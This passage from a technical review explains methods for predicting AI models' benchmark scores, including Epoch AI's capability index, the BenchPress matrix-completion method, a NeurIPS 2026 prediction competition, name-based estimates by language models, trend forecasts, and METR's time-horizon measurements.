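The scores don't determine the scale. Adding the same amount to every capability and difficulty leaves all predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them while halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues therefore gave WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI publishes the index on a different scale, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. It requires at least four benchmark scores for each model.

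One can predict a missing score by estimating the model's capability from its existing scores and putting that estimate into the formula for the missing benchmark. The average R² was 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. These values were calculated on scores used to fit the formulas, so accuracy on new scores is probably lower.

Some of the errors follow a pattern. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted from its general capability and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that developers favour different skills. Epoch AI partly addresses the problem with separate indices for particular fields. A model with a maths index of 160 does as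 well on maths as expected of a model with a general index of 160, even if its own general index is 155.

Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty of new benchmarks on which nearly every model scores close to zero, because the data cover only the flat bottom of the curve. Its predictions for the next, stronger model would then be too low, which would be a serious error for a developer who wants to know whether a new model has gained an ability that earlier ones lacked. The index may also be too high for some models, because developers can train towards well-known benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, do this more.

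### How BenchPress completes the table

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress to fill in missing scores. It describes a model's profile as well as its general level. They collected scores from developers' announcements, technical reports and public leaderboards, which gave them a table of 188 models and 316 benchmarks with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged duplicate settings and versions, since otherwise many missing scores could be copied from an almost identical row or column. They then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least 8, which left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 2,604 scores filling 23.3% of the cells.

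To find out how many numbers per model (the rank) the table supports, they hid some scores, predicted them at different ranks and measured the errors. Rank 2 gave the smallest error. In the version of the test closest to BenchPress, this was still true when they removed the 17 newest models and predicted each of them from older models and some of its own scores. Two components also accounted for more than 90% of the variation in blocks of the table with no missing scores, but this is weaker evidence because the blocks were small. The one with 13 benchmarks contained only six models, and a few numbers per model will describe any table of six rows fairly well.

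The first component follows general capability, and scores on all 133 benchmarks rise with it. The second separates coding and long-document tasks from competition maths and web search.

BenchPress first applies the logit, log(s/(100 − s)), to each percentage score s. This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where scores bunch together. A rise from 95% to 98% then counts about as much as a rise from 50% to 72%. Next it standardizes each benchmark, by subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation. Its prediction on this new scale is

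overall average + model's offset + benchmark's offset + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂),

where u₁ and u₂ belong to the model and v₁ and v₂ belong to the benchmark. Standardizing has already set every benchmark's average to zero, so the overall average and the benchmark's offset are zero too. What remains is the model's own average plus a correction for its profile. BenchPress therefore uses three numbers for each model, one for its level and two for its profile.

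Suppose a new model has taken three tests, and its developer wants to predict its score on a fourth, a test of web search. The averages, the standard deviations and each benchmark's two numbers come from earlier models.

| Test | Score | Logit | Average and standard deviation of logits | Standardized score | Difference from the model's average | v₁, v₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 87% | 1.90 | 0.6, 1.0 | 1.30 | 0.60 | 1, 0.5 |
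| Coding | 56% | 0.24 | 0.0, 0.8 | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1, 0.5 |
| Science | 70% | 0.85 | 0.4, 0.9 | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0, −1 |
| Web search | ? | ? | −0.5, 0.9 | ? | ? | 0.8, 0.4 |

The model's average standardized score is 0.70. Its two profile numbers should reproduce the differences from that average as closely as possible, with a penalty of 0.1 that keeps them from becoming large when there is little data. In this example the two can be worked out separately:

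u₁ = (1 × 0.60 + (−1) × (−0.40) + 0 × (−0.20))/(1 + 1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.48,

u₂ = (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × (−0.40) + (−1) × (−0.20))/(0.25 + 0.25 + 1 + 0.1) = 0.19.

For web search the correction is 0.8 × 0.48 + 0.4 × 0.19 = 0.46, so the predicted standardized score is 0.70 + 0.46 = 1.16. Undoing the standardization gives a logit of −0.5 + 0.9 × 1.16 = 0.54, which is a score of 63%. Without the correction, the prediction would have been 53%. The correction raises the prediction because this model is better at maths than at coding, and such models tend to do well at web search.

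In practice the benchmarks' numbers aren't known beforehand, so BenchPress starts with random values for them and calculates every model's numbers as above. It then holds the models' numbers fixed and calculates the benchmarks' numbers in the same way, repeating both steps until the values settle. This procedure is called alternating least squares. BenchPress runs it from ten random starts and averages the results.

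Zeng and Papailiopoulos measured the method's median error of 4.6 points by hiding part of each model's scores. Predicting the benchmark's average for every model gave an error of about 10 points, and crudely adjusting for each model's overall strength reduced it to about 8. They also adapted observational scaling laws to the table, which gave an error of 5.9 points. Those laws need a set of benchmarks that nearly every model has been tested on, and few public models have been tested on the same ones.

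The results were similar on other data. An August 2026 version of the table, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, gave an error of 4.4 points. The error was about 2.9 points on each of two independent collections of scores, HELM and Every Eval Ever. Simply guessing the median score for each benchmark gave errors of 4.1 points on HELM and 7.0 on Every Eval Ever, so the improvement on HELM was only a little more than a point.

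### Predicting models released later

When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid scores at random, the table still contained models newer than the one they were predicting, but a developer with a new model has only older ones to work from. To imitate the developer's situation, they predicted each of 27 models, released between DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and GPT-5.1 in November 2025, from models released before it. For each one, they revealed one, five or ten randomly chosen *seed scores*, the few results measured on a new model in order to predict the rest.

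The median error for a typical model was 9.20 points with one seed score, 4.83 with five, and 2.57 with ten. But these figures count the seed scores themselves as predictions with no error. This makes little difference for a model with many scores, but a very large difference for a model with few.

| Model | Known scores | Error with 1 seed score | With 5 | With 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 Beta | 21 | 9.2 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
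| Claude Opus 4 | 23 | 10.6 | 3.3 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 24 | 9.3 | 4.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 7.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 14.0 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79 | 9.1 | 7.0 | 5.7 |

With ten seed scores, 10 of Grok 3 Beta's 21 errors are zero by definition, so the median is the smallest of the other 11. The three models with the longest records are a better guide. Their errors with ten seed scores were between 4 and 6 points, which agrees with the 4.6 points found when only hidden scores were counted. Most of the improvement from one seed score to five is probably real, but much of the improvement from five to ten comes from how the errors were counted.

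A developer can also choose which tests to run. Zeng and Papailiopoulos built a set of five by adding, at each step, the benchmark that most reduced the error across the table. The set was GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 (abstract puzzles), and its median error was 3.93 points. A set limited to cheaper tests had a median error of 4.55 points, so the most expensive benchmarks added little. However, they used the same scores to choose both sets and to measure the error, and they again counted the seed scores as exact. Errors would probably be larger for a new model, and they advise repeating the selection whenever the table changes.

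The ordering results, including the 92.1% for pairs at least five points apart, also come from scores hidden at random, not from later models. Picking out the best models is harder than ordering pairs. When some scores were predictions, the top tenth on a typical benchmark contained only 72% of the models that belonged there.

### Which predictions to trust

Most models were fairly predictable, although the error varied roughly 40-fold between them. For 74 of the 84 models, the typical error was below 15% of the true score, and the other ten formed a long tail of larger errors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons why some predictions are better than others, partly by deleting data and checking whether the errors grew.

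Predictions were better when the table contained another model with a very similar pattern of scores (a correlation of at least 0.95), and when more of the target's own scores were known. Predictions for the newest third of models were better when based on the middle third than when based on the oldest third. Strong models were easier to predict than weak ones, and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, were easier to predict than other models. Predictions were also better for benchmarks that had scores from many models and were closely correlated with another benchmark, and worse for benchmarks where models' scores were widely spread.

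When Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all other models from the same developer, the increase in error was not significant at their threshold of 0.01, though it came very close on one of their two measures (p = 0.011). Removing benchmarks on the same topic also made no clear difference. The most useful model class for filling in scores therefore seems to be a group of models with similar results, regardless of developer.

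We can use these findings to identify the safer predictions in advance. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small neural network to estimate the error of each prediction from how much data supports it and how much the results of several alternative methods differ. Keeping only the predictions with the lowest estimated error reduced the median error considerably.

| Share of predictions kept | Median error in points |
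|---|---|
| All | 4.6 |
| Most trusted 60% | 3.10 |
| Most trusted 40% | 2.51 |
| Most trusted 20% | 1.83 |

For the most trusted fifth of predictions, the error is no larger than the usual variation between identical runs of a test. A developer who wants a rough score could reasonably skip many of those tests. This is less reassuring for safety, because the easiest scores to predict belong to familiar models on widely used benchmarks.

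Large errors remain common across the whole table. The range that should contain the true score 90% of the time is about 27 points wide, or 13.5 points either side of the prediction, and the 95% range is about 35 points wide. If the errors followed a bell curve with a median absolute error of 4.6 points, these ranges would be about 22 and 27 points wide.

The formula for combining a prior with a measurement shows how much weight to give such a prediction. A bell curve with a 90% range of 27 points has a standard deviation of about 8.2 points. If the developer also runs a quick test with a standard deviation of 4 points, the test should get 81% of the weight. With a standard deviation of 8.2 points, an average BenchPress prediction provides about as much information as 33 test questions. That is useful if each question is an hour-long software task, but it saves very little on a multiple-choice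 exam that a model can finish in minutes.

### Unfamiliar developers and stronger models

A new model can differ from the models in the table in at least two ways. It may come from a family the table doesn't include, or it may be stronger than every model in the table. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) tests both cases on a related problem, predicting a model's full score on a benchmark from its answers to a tenth of the questions. This should be easier than predicting the score from other benchmarks, because the questions come from the benchmark itself.

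The method uses answers from 30 models that have taken the whole test. It picks questions whose results are highly informative about the total score without repeating information from the other chosen questions. It then fits a regression that includes pairs of questions, since getting both right can be more informative than the two results taken separately.

In the first experiment, Bowyer and colleagues removed a whole family, such as Qwen or Llama, from the data and predicted its members' scores. Across six benchmarks, the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 1.90 points when the test models came from the same mix as the 30 source models and 1.92 when they came from a missing family. Like the BenchPress result on developers, this suggests that an unfamiliar developer does not in itself make predictions much worse. However, the experiment held out only five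 families, and the margin of uncertainty was 0.18 points either way.

In the second experiment, they fitted the method to the weaker half of the models and applied it to the strongest 30%, and the error rose from 1.93 points to 11.36. Drawing the source models from the weakest 70% only reduced it to 8.58. Averaging the results on a random tenth of the questions gave an error of 3.8 points, about a third of the method's 11.36. The questions that best separate weak models may be ones that every strong model gets right, and the regression was fitted only to total scores lower than those it had to predict.

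A prediction can still help in this situation if the developer uses the new model's answers to correct it. Bowyer and colleagues tested an existing method that predicts the new model's result on every question, measures how far off the predictions are on a random sample of questions, and adjusts the total by that amount. Its error on the strongest models was 3.6 points, slightly lower than the error from using the random sample alone.

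A frontier developer faces the harder case whenever a new model is clearly stronger than every earlier one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos think observational scaling laws suit this case better than BenchPress, because those laws are designed to extend a trend beyond the models already scored. BenchPress did predict later models in the test on 27 releases, but each time it could use everything released up to that date, and many of the targets were smaller or cheaper models that did not advance the frontier.

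### Gaps in the public record

Every test of BenchPress compares its predictions with published scores. Developers choose which results to publish, and they may leave out benchmarks on which a model did badly. BenchPress may therefore be less accurate on missing scores than on published ones, and no one can check this without running the missing tests. Popular models and benchmarks also account for a large share of the scores in the table, but predictions would save the most work where the table is emptiest.

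Developers supplied many of the scores themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos put the share at about four in five in one place and about half in another. Such scores may be higher than an independent tester would get, and they come from different prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning time. BenchPress learns from this mixture, so it predicts roughly what score would be published, not what a controlled test would find. Epoch AI reduces the problem for its index by running some benchmarks itself and collecting results from independent leaderboards.

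The table also still contains some closely related benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam and its text-only version. A known score on one makes the other easy to predict, which lowers the average error. A test of a new kind of ability has no closely related benchmark to predict from, and removing such benchmarks made predictions worse.

Tests of dangerous capabilities are often in that position. Maths, coding and tool use account for more than half of the 133 benchmarks in the table. It includes CyberGym, a test of computer-security skills, but no test of help with biological or chemical weapons. Every other benchmark had a closer match than the one general safety benchmark, whose best match had a correlation of only 0.62. One reason may be that a safety score reflects a model's propensities as well as its capabilities.

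Epoch AI has a separate index for cyber abilities that draws on tests outside the general index. A similar index for biology would need results from many models on the same tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos varied how many models' scores BenchPress was given on each of 23 well-covered benchmarks. The range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time was about 23 points wide with 20 models and about 32 with five. A developer who has given an in-house biology test to only a handful of models could expect a range at least that wide, even before accounting for the chance that the new model is stronger than all of them.

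## Predicting a system from its name and description

Filling in a model's missing scores requires at least a few measured ones. Before the first test, a developer or buyer may have only the model's name, its release date and a description of the task. A language model can estimate the score from these because its training text includes a lot about earlier AI systems. The estimate costs almost nothing to produce, but it depends on what people had already written about the system.

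### A competition on predicting answers

*The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition at NeurIPS 2026*, by the Stanford University research group AIMS, sets out the rules of a contest to predict whether AI systems will answer questions correctly, with little or no testing. (NeurIPS is a large machine-learning conference.) Each competing program receives a system's name, developer, release date, harness and reasoning setting, along with the text of a question. It must give the probability that the system answers correctly. AIMS keeps the test benchmarks secret. Programs may call approved language models but may not search the web.

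AIMS scores each program after it has received 0, 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 of the system's graded answers on the benchmark. Each score is the Brier score averaged over the questions. Lower is better, and always predicting 50% gives 0.25. The final score is a weighted average of the six scores, with half the weight on those at 0, 1 and 3 answers.

Much of the Brier score would remain even if a program knew a system's success rate exactly, because single answers are still uncertain. If the success rate is p and the program predicts q for every question, the expected score is

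p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

For a system that is right 70% of the time, predicting 50% on every question gives a Brier score of 0.25, and predicting 70% gives 0.21. A program can score below 0.21 only by identifying which questions are harder for that system.

The entry from Ergun and colleagues, which uses no language model, scored 0.188 in its one online run. On public data, its Brier score was 0.253 before the first answer, slightly worse than always predicting 50%, and fell to 0.174 after 31 answers. Counting these weak priors as 32 answers instead of two worsened the final score on the public data from 0.200 to 0.229.

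Teams could submit code until 20 November 2026, according to AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Competition is open*. Each trial run during the competition drew a new sample of systems and questions, so trial scores can't be used to rank entries.

### What a name is worth

Shan and colleagues entered the same competition with estimates from Claude Opus 5.5. They asked it what fraction of a benchmark's questions a system would answer correctly. The prompt included the competition's details about the system, up to eight sample questions, and eight examples of other systems' measured accuracy on other benchmarks.

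They measured an estimate's value by how many of the system's own graded answers would give an equally accurate one. If k of n answers are correct, their simple estimate from answers alone is (k + 1)/(n + 2). With no answers, this gives 50%, which is 25 points off for a system with a true accuracy of 75%. With eight answers, it is typically about 13 points off for the same system. On 400 cases (each one system on one benchmark) from 44 benchmarks they had not used in development, a guess of 50% was also off by about 25 points and Claude's estimate by 13, so Claude's estimate was worth eight answers. On the 277 competition cases, the guess was off by 20 points and Claude's estimate, which was worth only four answers, by 17. An average BenchPress prediction is worth about 33 answers.

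Before using Claude's estimate q, Shan and colleagues move it a quarter of the way towards one half:

m = 0.5 + 0.75(q − 0.5).

They then update m with the same formula as Ergun and colleagues, except that m counts as four answers instead of two. After n graded answers with k correct,

prediction = (k + 4m)/(n + 4).

Suppose Claude estimates 80% for a system. Then m, the prediction before any answers, is 0.725. If the system gets 5 of its first 7 questions right, the prediction becomes (5 + 4 × 0.725)/(7 + 4), or about 72%. If Claude had estimated 40%, m would have been 0.425 and the prediction after the same seven answers would have been about 61%.

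The two starting predictions were 30 percentage points apart. After seven answers, the gap is only 11 points, because the starting prediction has 4/11 of the weight. The effect of a wrong starting prediction on the Brier score shrinks faster, because it depends on the square of the error. If a system's true accuracy is 70% and the starting prediction is off by 17 points, that error adds about 0.029 to the expected score before any answers and 0.004 after seven. Chance variation in the seven answers adds about 0.012, three times as much.

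Shan and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated the full predictor with three different starting values: 50%, Claude's estimate and the system's true accuracy. After about seven answers, the three errors were almost the same. The error rose initially when the predictor started at the true accuracy, because the first few answers pulled the prediction away from the right value. A name-based estimate is therefore most useful when graded answers are hard to get, or when nobody can run the system yet.

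The estimate also helped on the competition's secret benchmarks. In five trial runs covering 39 different cases, its Brier score before the first answer was 0.199, compared with 0.250 for a guess of 50%. It reduced the error in 33 of the 39 cases.

### Comparing systems by name

A buyer may care less about a system's exact score than about which system is better. Shan and colleagues measured how much of the true difference between systems the estimates explain:

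K = 1 − Var(e)/(r · Var(a)).

Here a stands for the systems' true accuracies on a benchmark, e stands for the errors of the estimates after subtracting their average, and r corrects for the noise from a limited number of questions. On seven benchmarks with at least 25 systems each, K was between 50% and 89%.

An error that all the estimates share doesn't affect K, so K can be 100% even when every estimate is 20 points too high. A high K is therefore useful for choosing between systems, but not for checking one against a safety threshold.

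Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each ranked 77 to 80% of pairs of systems correctly. Always ranking the newer system higher was right for 64% of pairs. Weighting each benchmark equally, instead of each pair, lowers the language models' accuracy to 71 to 75% and that of the release-date rule to 63%.

Nearly all of this ability came from the system's name. In a larger test, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when given the name and sample questions, and 82.0% when also given the other details. On a smaller set of 71 cases, hiding the name, developer and release date raised its error from 14.1 points to 21.1, close to the 21.7 points that always guessing 50% would give.

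Some of the information is visible in the name. Shan and colleagues fitted a regression to features such as the parameter count, the version number and words like "mini" or "pro", together with the developer and release date. The regression ordered 74.4% of pairs correctly, about 7 percentage points less than Claude did from the name. Claude's estimates also contained some information about capability profiles. Adding them to a prediction based on two general factors for each system reduced the squared error by 42%, although that prediction alone explained only 22% of the differences between systems.

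Claude could often tell which of two systems was stronger, but it was much worse at predicting which questions would be hard for them. On four of five large benchmarks, its estimates explained 69 to 91% of the differences between systems, while its difficulty ratings explained only 7 to 42% of the differences between questions.

### Systems newer than the training data

The seven benchmarks, and all the systems compared on them, are older than Claude Opus 5.5's training cutoff, the date its training text ends, which is June 2026. A developer about to release a new model needs predictions for a system newer than the cutoff. Shan and colleagues therefore compared systems released before and after each language model's cutoff. The table shows the percentage of pairs each language model ordered correctly, minus the percentage that release date ordered correctly.

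| Language model making the estimates | Systems from before its cutoff | Systems from after its cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | +21 | −4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff is June 2024, so the data include many later systems. Its advantage falls from 14 points to 3 when each pair counts equally, but the size of the drop depends on the weighting.

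Lost knowledge may not be the only reason for these drops. The regression on name features lost about as much accuracy on the same newer systems, which suggests that newer systems are harder to order from their names by any method. Claude beat the regression by only 3 points on these systems, and the 90% interval reached zero. It beat release date by 8 points because it ranked systems from Anthropic and OpenAI above those from other developers. It did no better than release date among the Anthropic and OpenAI systems alone, or among the others alone. Published scores on other benchmarks worked best for the newer systems, ordering 83% of pairs correctly.

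Claude also predicted poorly on new benchmarks. On eight benchmarks released after its cutoff, it ordered only 2 points more pairs correctly than ordering by release date would, with a 90% interval from −1 to +6. In a small pilot of 13 cases, all involving systems released in or after June 2026, its estimates were off by 30 points, compared with 32 for a guess of 50%.

The estimates could also make predictions worse. Shan and colleagues simulated the competition on eight benchmarks with named systems that they had never used in development. Before the first answer, Claude's estimates improved the Brier score on five benchmarks, by up to 0.059, and worsened it on the other three, by up to 0.056. Over the whole learning curve, the estimates made no measurable difference.

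### Remembering scores or reasoning about classes

A language model's training data may include the score it is asked to predict, or text about the system's general reputation. The model may also infer from the name that the system is a small model from a strong developer. Only this kind of inference would still work for a system that nobody has written about.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested how much the names of models and benchmarks help a language model predict a missing score when it already has other scores. They gave GPT-5.5 some of a model's known scores, along with results from the five models whose scores correlated most closely with them. The median error was 3.50 points with the real names and 4.70 with labels such as "Benchmark A". The latter is about the same as the 4.63 of BenchPress, which uses only the scores.

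Real names therefore removed about a quarter of the error. Zeng and Papailiopoulos attribute this advantage to memory of the models and benchmarks. Some of it may be recall of the missing scores, since they came from public announcements and leaderboards that could have been in GPT-5.5's training data. But a benchmark's name can also show that it tests web search, which helps a language model identify which other scores are relevant. The experiment hid model and benchmark names together, so it can't separate these explanations.

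Shan and colleagues added the benchmark's name to Claude's prompt, which reduced the error only from 14.1 to 13.6 points. If Claude were mostly recalling exact scores, the name should have helped more. However, the sample questions may already have been enough for Claude to identify the benchmark.

The results for systems newer than Claude's training cutoff are more informative. Claude's estimates for them reflected little beyond a ranking of developers, and all the systems from one developer form a very wide class. Its estimates for older systems were much better, probably because people had already published information about them, whether or not that included the exact scores. If so, an estimate based on a system's name is partly a summary of other people's tests, and few tests have been published for a model that is about to be released.

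### Predicting from a description of the task

The opposite problem is predicting how a familiar model will do on a new test. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, collected 2,290 published results for GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each result, a language model described the task and experimental setup without naming the dataset or giving any scores. Other language models then predicted the result from this description, on a scale from 0 to 100.

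GPT-5's predictions missed by an average of 14.7 points for results from 2023 and 2024, and by 14.8 for results from 2025, which came after its training cutoff. Always guessing the average result would have missed by 21.4 and 23.0 points, respectively. To further reduce the risk of leaked answers, Park and colleagues collected 79 results from newly released papers and had GPT-5 predict them before search engines had indexed the papers. Its average error was 15.0 points without web search and 14.1 with it. With search, the error was 9.3 points on the 23 predictions in which GPT-5 reported more than 50% confidence.

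GPT-5's predictions did not get worse after its cutoff, probably because GPT-4 and GPT-4o were familiar throughout and only the tests were new. Its task also differed from Claude's, since Park and colleagues asked GPT-5 how hard different tests are for one model, while Shan and colleagues asked Claude how different systems compare on one test.

People also found the task difficult. Seven doctoral students made 140 predictions from the same descriptions and were off by 19.6 points on average, compared with 21.7 for guessing the average.

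Ranking two tests by difficulty was easier than predicting a score. Park and colleagues compared parts of the same benchmark under identical conditions, and GPT-5 ordered them far better than chance. Its average error on scores was only 4 to 5 points lower than that of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, but its share of correctly ordered pairs was nearly 20 percentage points higher. A researcher deciding which of several tests to build could use such a ranking even if the predicted scores were inaccurate.

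Park and colleagues also examined the 100 largest prediction errors on tests scored by accuracy. In 34, the prediction was too close to the score expected from random guessing. In 32, it underestimated how much mistakes build up over several steps. Another 22 came from assuming that a generally capable model would be equally capable at the specific task, which is a mistake about the capability profile. Real forecasts might be worse, because these descriptions came from finished papers and an early plan for a test would contain less detail.

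Published results on related tasks can reduce the error. In *Litmus (Re)Agent*, Mittal, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied this for languages in which few researchers have tested models. Their team of GPT-4.1 agents searches a restricted collection of papers, compares languages by features such as grammar and geography, and predicts how a family of models will perform on a task in a given language. On 750 questions, the system's average error was 10.4 points, compared with 16.5 when GPT-4.1 answered directly from the evidence. The system's error ranged from 5.1 points for summarization to 20.0 for mathematical reasoning, where answering directly was slightly more accurate.

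The error was 9.4 points when the papers covered the same model family and language, 9.0 when they covered the same family in a similar language, and 11.9 when they covered neither the family nor the language. One likely reason the error stayed high even when the papers covered both is that a family contains several versions, whose scores can differ widely. The papers also measured performance inconsistently.

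The system correctly answered only 21.6% of another 750 questions about which model or language would score highest. An error of 10 points is often larger than the gap between the best candidates. Mittal and colleagues recommend using such predictions to decide what to test first, and running the actual tests when the stakes are high.

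## Trend forecasts checked against later frontier models

Safety planning often concerns models that nobody has built yet, so forecasters can't judge them by name or reputation. They can still extend past trends to a future date, because each year's best models have beaten the previous year's by fairly regular amounts. Such a forecast is about the *frontier*, meaning the best performance that any model has reached by a given date.

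### Release date as a stand-in for compute and methods

Release date predicts performance because developers use more training compute each year and find better training methods. Compute alone doesn't account for the better methods, and most frontier developers no longer disclose how much they use.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six routes from a date or an amount of compute to a benchmark score. Two of the routes are direct, with an S-shaped curve fitted to scores against release date or against the logarithm of training compute. The other four, like observational scaling laws, go through a general measure of capability, z:

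z = c·x + d,

score = σ(e·z + f),

where x is the date or the logarithm of compute, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. For z they tried the first principal component of a model's scores on other benchmarks, and also its Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Among frontier models, both measures rose almost in a straight line with date and with compute (R² above 0.91).

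They tested the routes on 38 models and six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups and predicted each group after the first from all the earlier ones. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models, where 0.1 means ten percentage points.

| Route to the benchmark score | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.119 | 0.125 |
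| Through Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| Through first principal component | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Using the date to predict a principal component, and then using that component to predict the score, gave an error about a third smaller than predicting the score directly from the date. Date didn't always predict better than compute, which was slightly more accurate on the direct route. Each group contained only a few frontier models, so small differences between routes may be due to chance. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the experiment provides little evidence about forecasts a year ahead.

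### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues also published forecasts in February 2025 for January 2026, a much longer interval. They used the date to predict Elo rating, then used the rating to predict test scores, because nearly every frontier model had an Elo rating and many lacked the scores needed for the principal component. They forecast scores on three tests of agents: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (computer-security challenges) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning).

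The weak-elicitation forecasts for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench used results from 17 models run with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The strong-elicitation forecasts added the best public results. The gap between the two setups was already large in the forecast data, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the simple tools and 62.2% with the best public setup.

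| Benchmark | January 2026, weak elicitation | January 2026, strong elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.73 | no forecast |

On SWE-bench Verified, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, which it released in November 2025. The strong forecast was about six points too high, and the weak forecast was much too low. In September 2025, Anthropic had reported 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used only a command line and a file editor.

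Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low. Nearly all their data came from models that had improved through larger pretraining runs, and developers had just begun training models to reason at length before acting. This new training probably explains most of the error in the weak forecast, because a model that has learned to plan and check its own work depends less on the tools around it. The strong forecast may have been too high because the fitted curve could rise to 100%. If a few of a benchmark's questions are faulty, no model can score 100%, and forecasts near that level will be too high.

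They also forecast that, with strong elicitation, models would reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With weak elicitation, they expected this in January 2028. The interval for reaching the expert baseline on RE-Bench ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use in planning.

*AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, also overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified, predicting that the best score would reach 85% by the end of August 2025. As a commenter noted on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), the actual figure that month was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, or about half the predicted rise.

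### How METR measures a time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the *time horizon* in March 2025. It is the task length, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model succeeds half the time (or at another stated rate). A time horizon has no upper limit, whereas the trend in a benchmark score must eventually flatten because the score can't pass 100%.

As METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task as quickly as they can. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can grade the results. The geometric mean of the successful attempts becomes the task's human time. Where METR has no reliable attempts, it uses an expert's estimate or times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts each task six times,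 and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is the curve from educational testing again, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty:

P(success) = σ(a(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the task's human time, h is the 50% horizon and a sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which the same curve reaches 80%:

h₈₀ = h · 2^(−1.39/a).

In August 2025, METR estimated GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes for 50% success and 25 minutes for 80% success, as tdo reported. These figures imply that a is about 0.56. The curve then gives GPT-5 about an 89% chance of completing a ten-minute task and about a one in four chance of completing an eight-hour task.

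The horizon describes how hard a task is, not how long the model works on it. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's contractors start without any background on the project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

### How fast the horizon has grown

In its original paper, METR found that the 50% time horizon of frontier models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential curve fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models.

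| Models included | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth in a year at the new rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9 times |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17 times |

(For models from before 2023, the new series reuses the old measurements.)

Both sets of tasks show faster growth in recent years. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Ryan Greenblatt, 2025) had already found this speedup in the old data, estimating a doubling time of about 185 days in 2024 and 135 in 2025. But the drop in METR's estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days came largely from the choice of tasks. With the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of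 difficulty.

The scale may also exaggerate some of the growth. METR assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for a model by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped that assumption and recalculated the horizons of 26 systems. Difficulty barely increased between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, and increased steadily outside that range. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

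In the new series, the horizon rose from under 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 to an hour for Claude Sonnet 3.7 in early 2025. Frontier models passed through the easy range between those dates, so a trend fitted to that period could overestimate later growth.

The human times are another source of error. METR's main analysis treats them as exact, even though some rest on one or two attempts and others are guesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, added this uncertainty and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A consistent error in the human times could still make every model's horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, which would shift the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

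A factor of 2.3 in the horizon is about 1.2 doublings, which would shift the forecast date for reaching a given horizon by five months at the rate since 2023. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which would make the human times for those tasks too short compared with the rest and change the slope.

### Forecasts of the horizon

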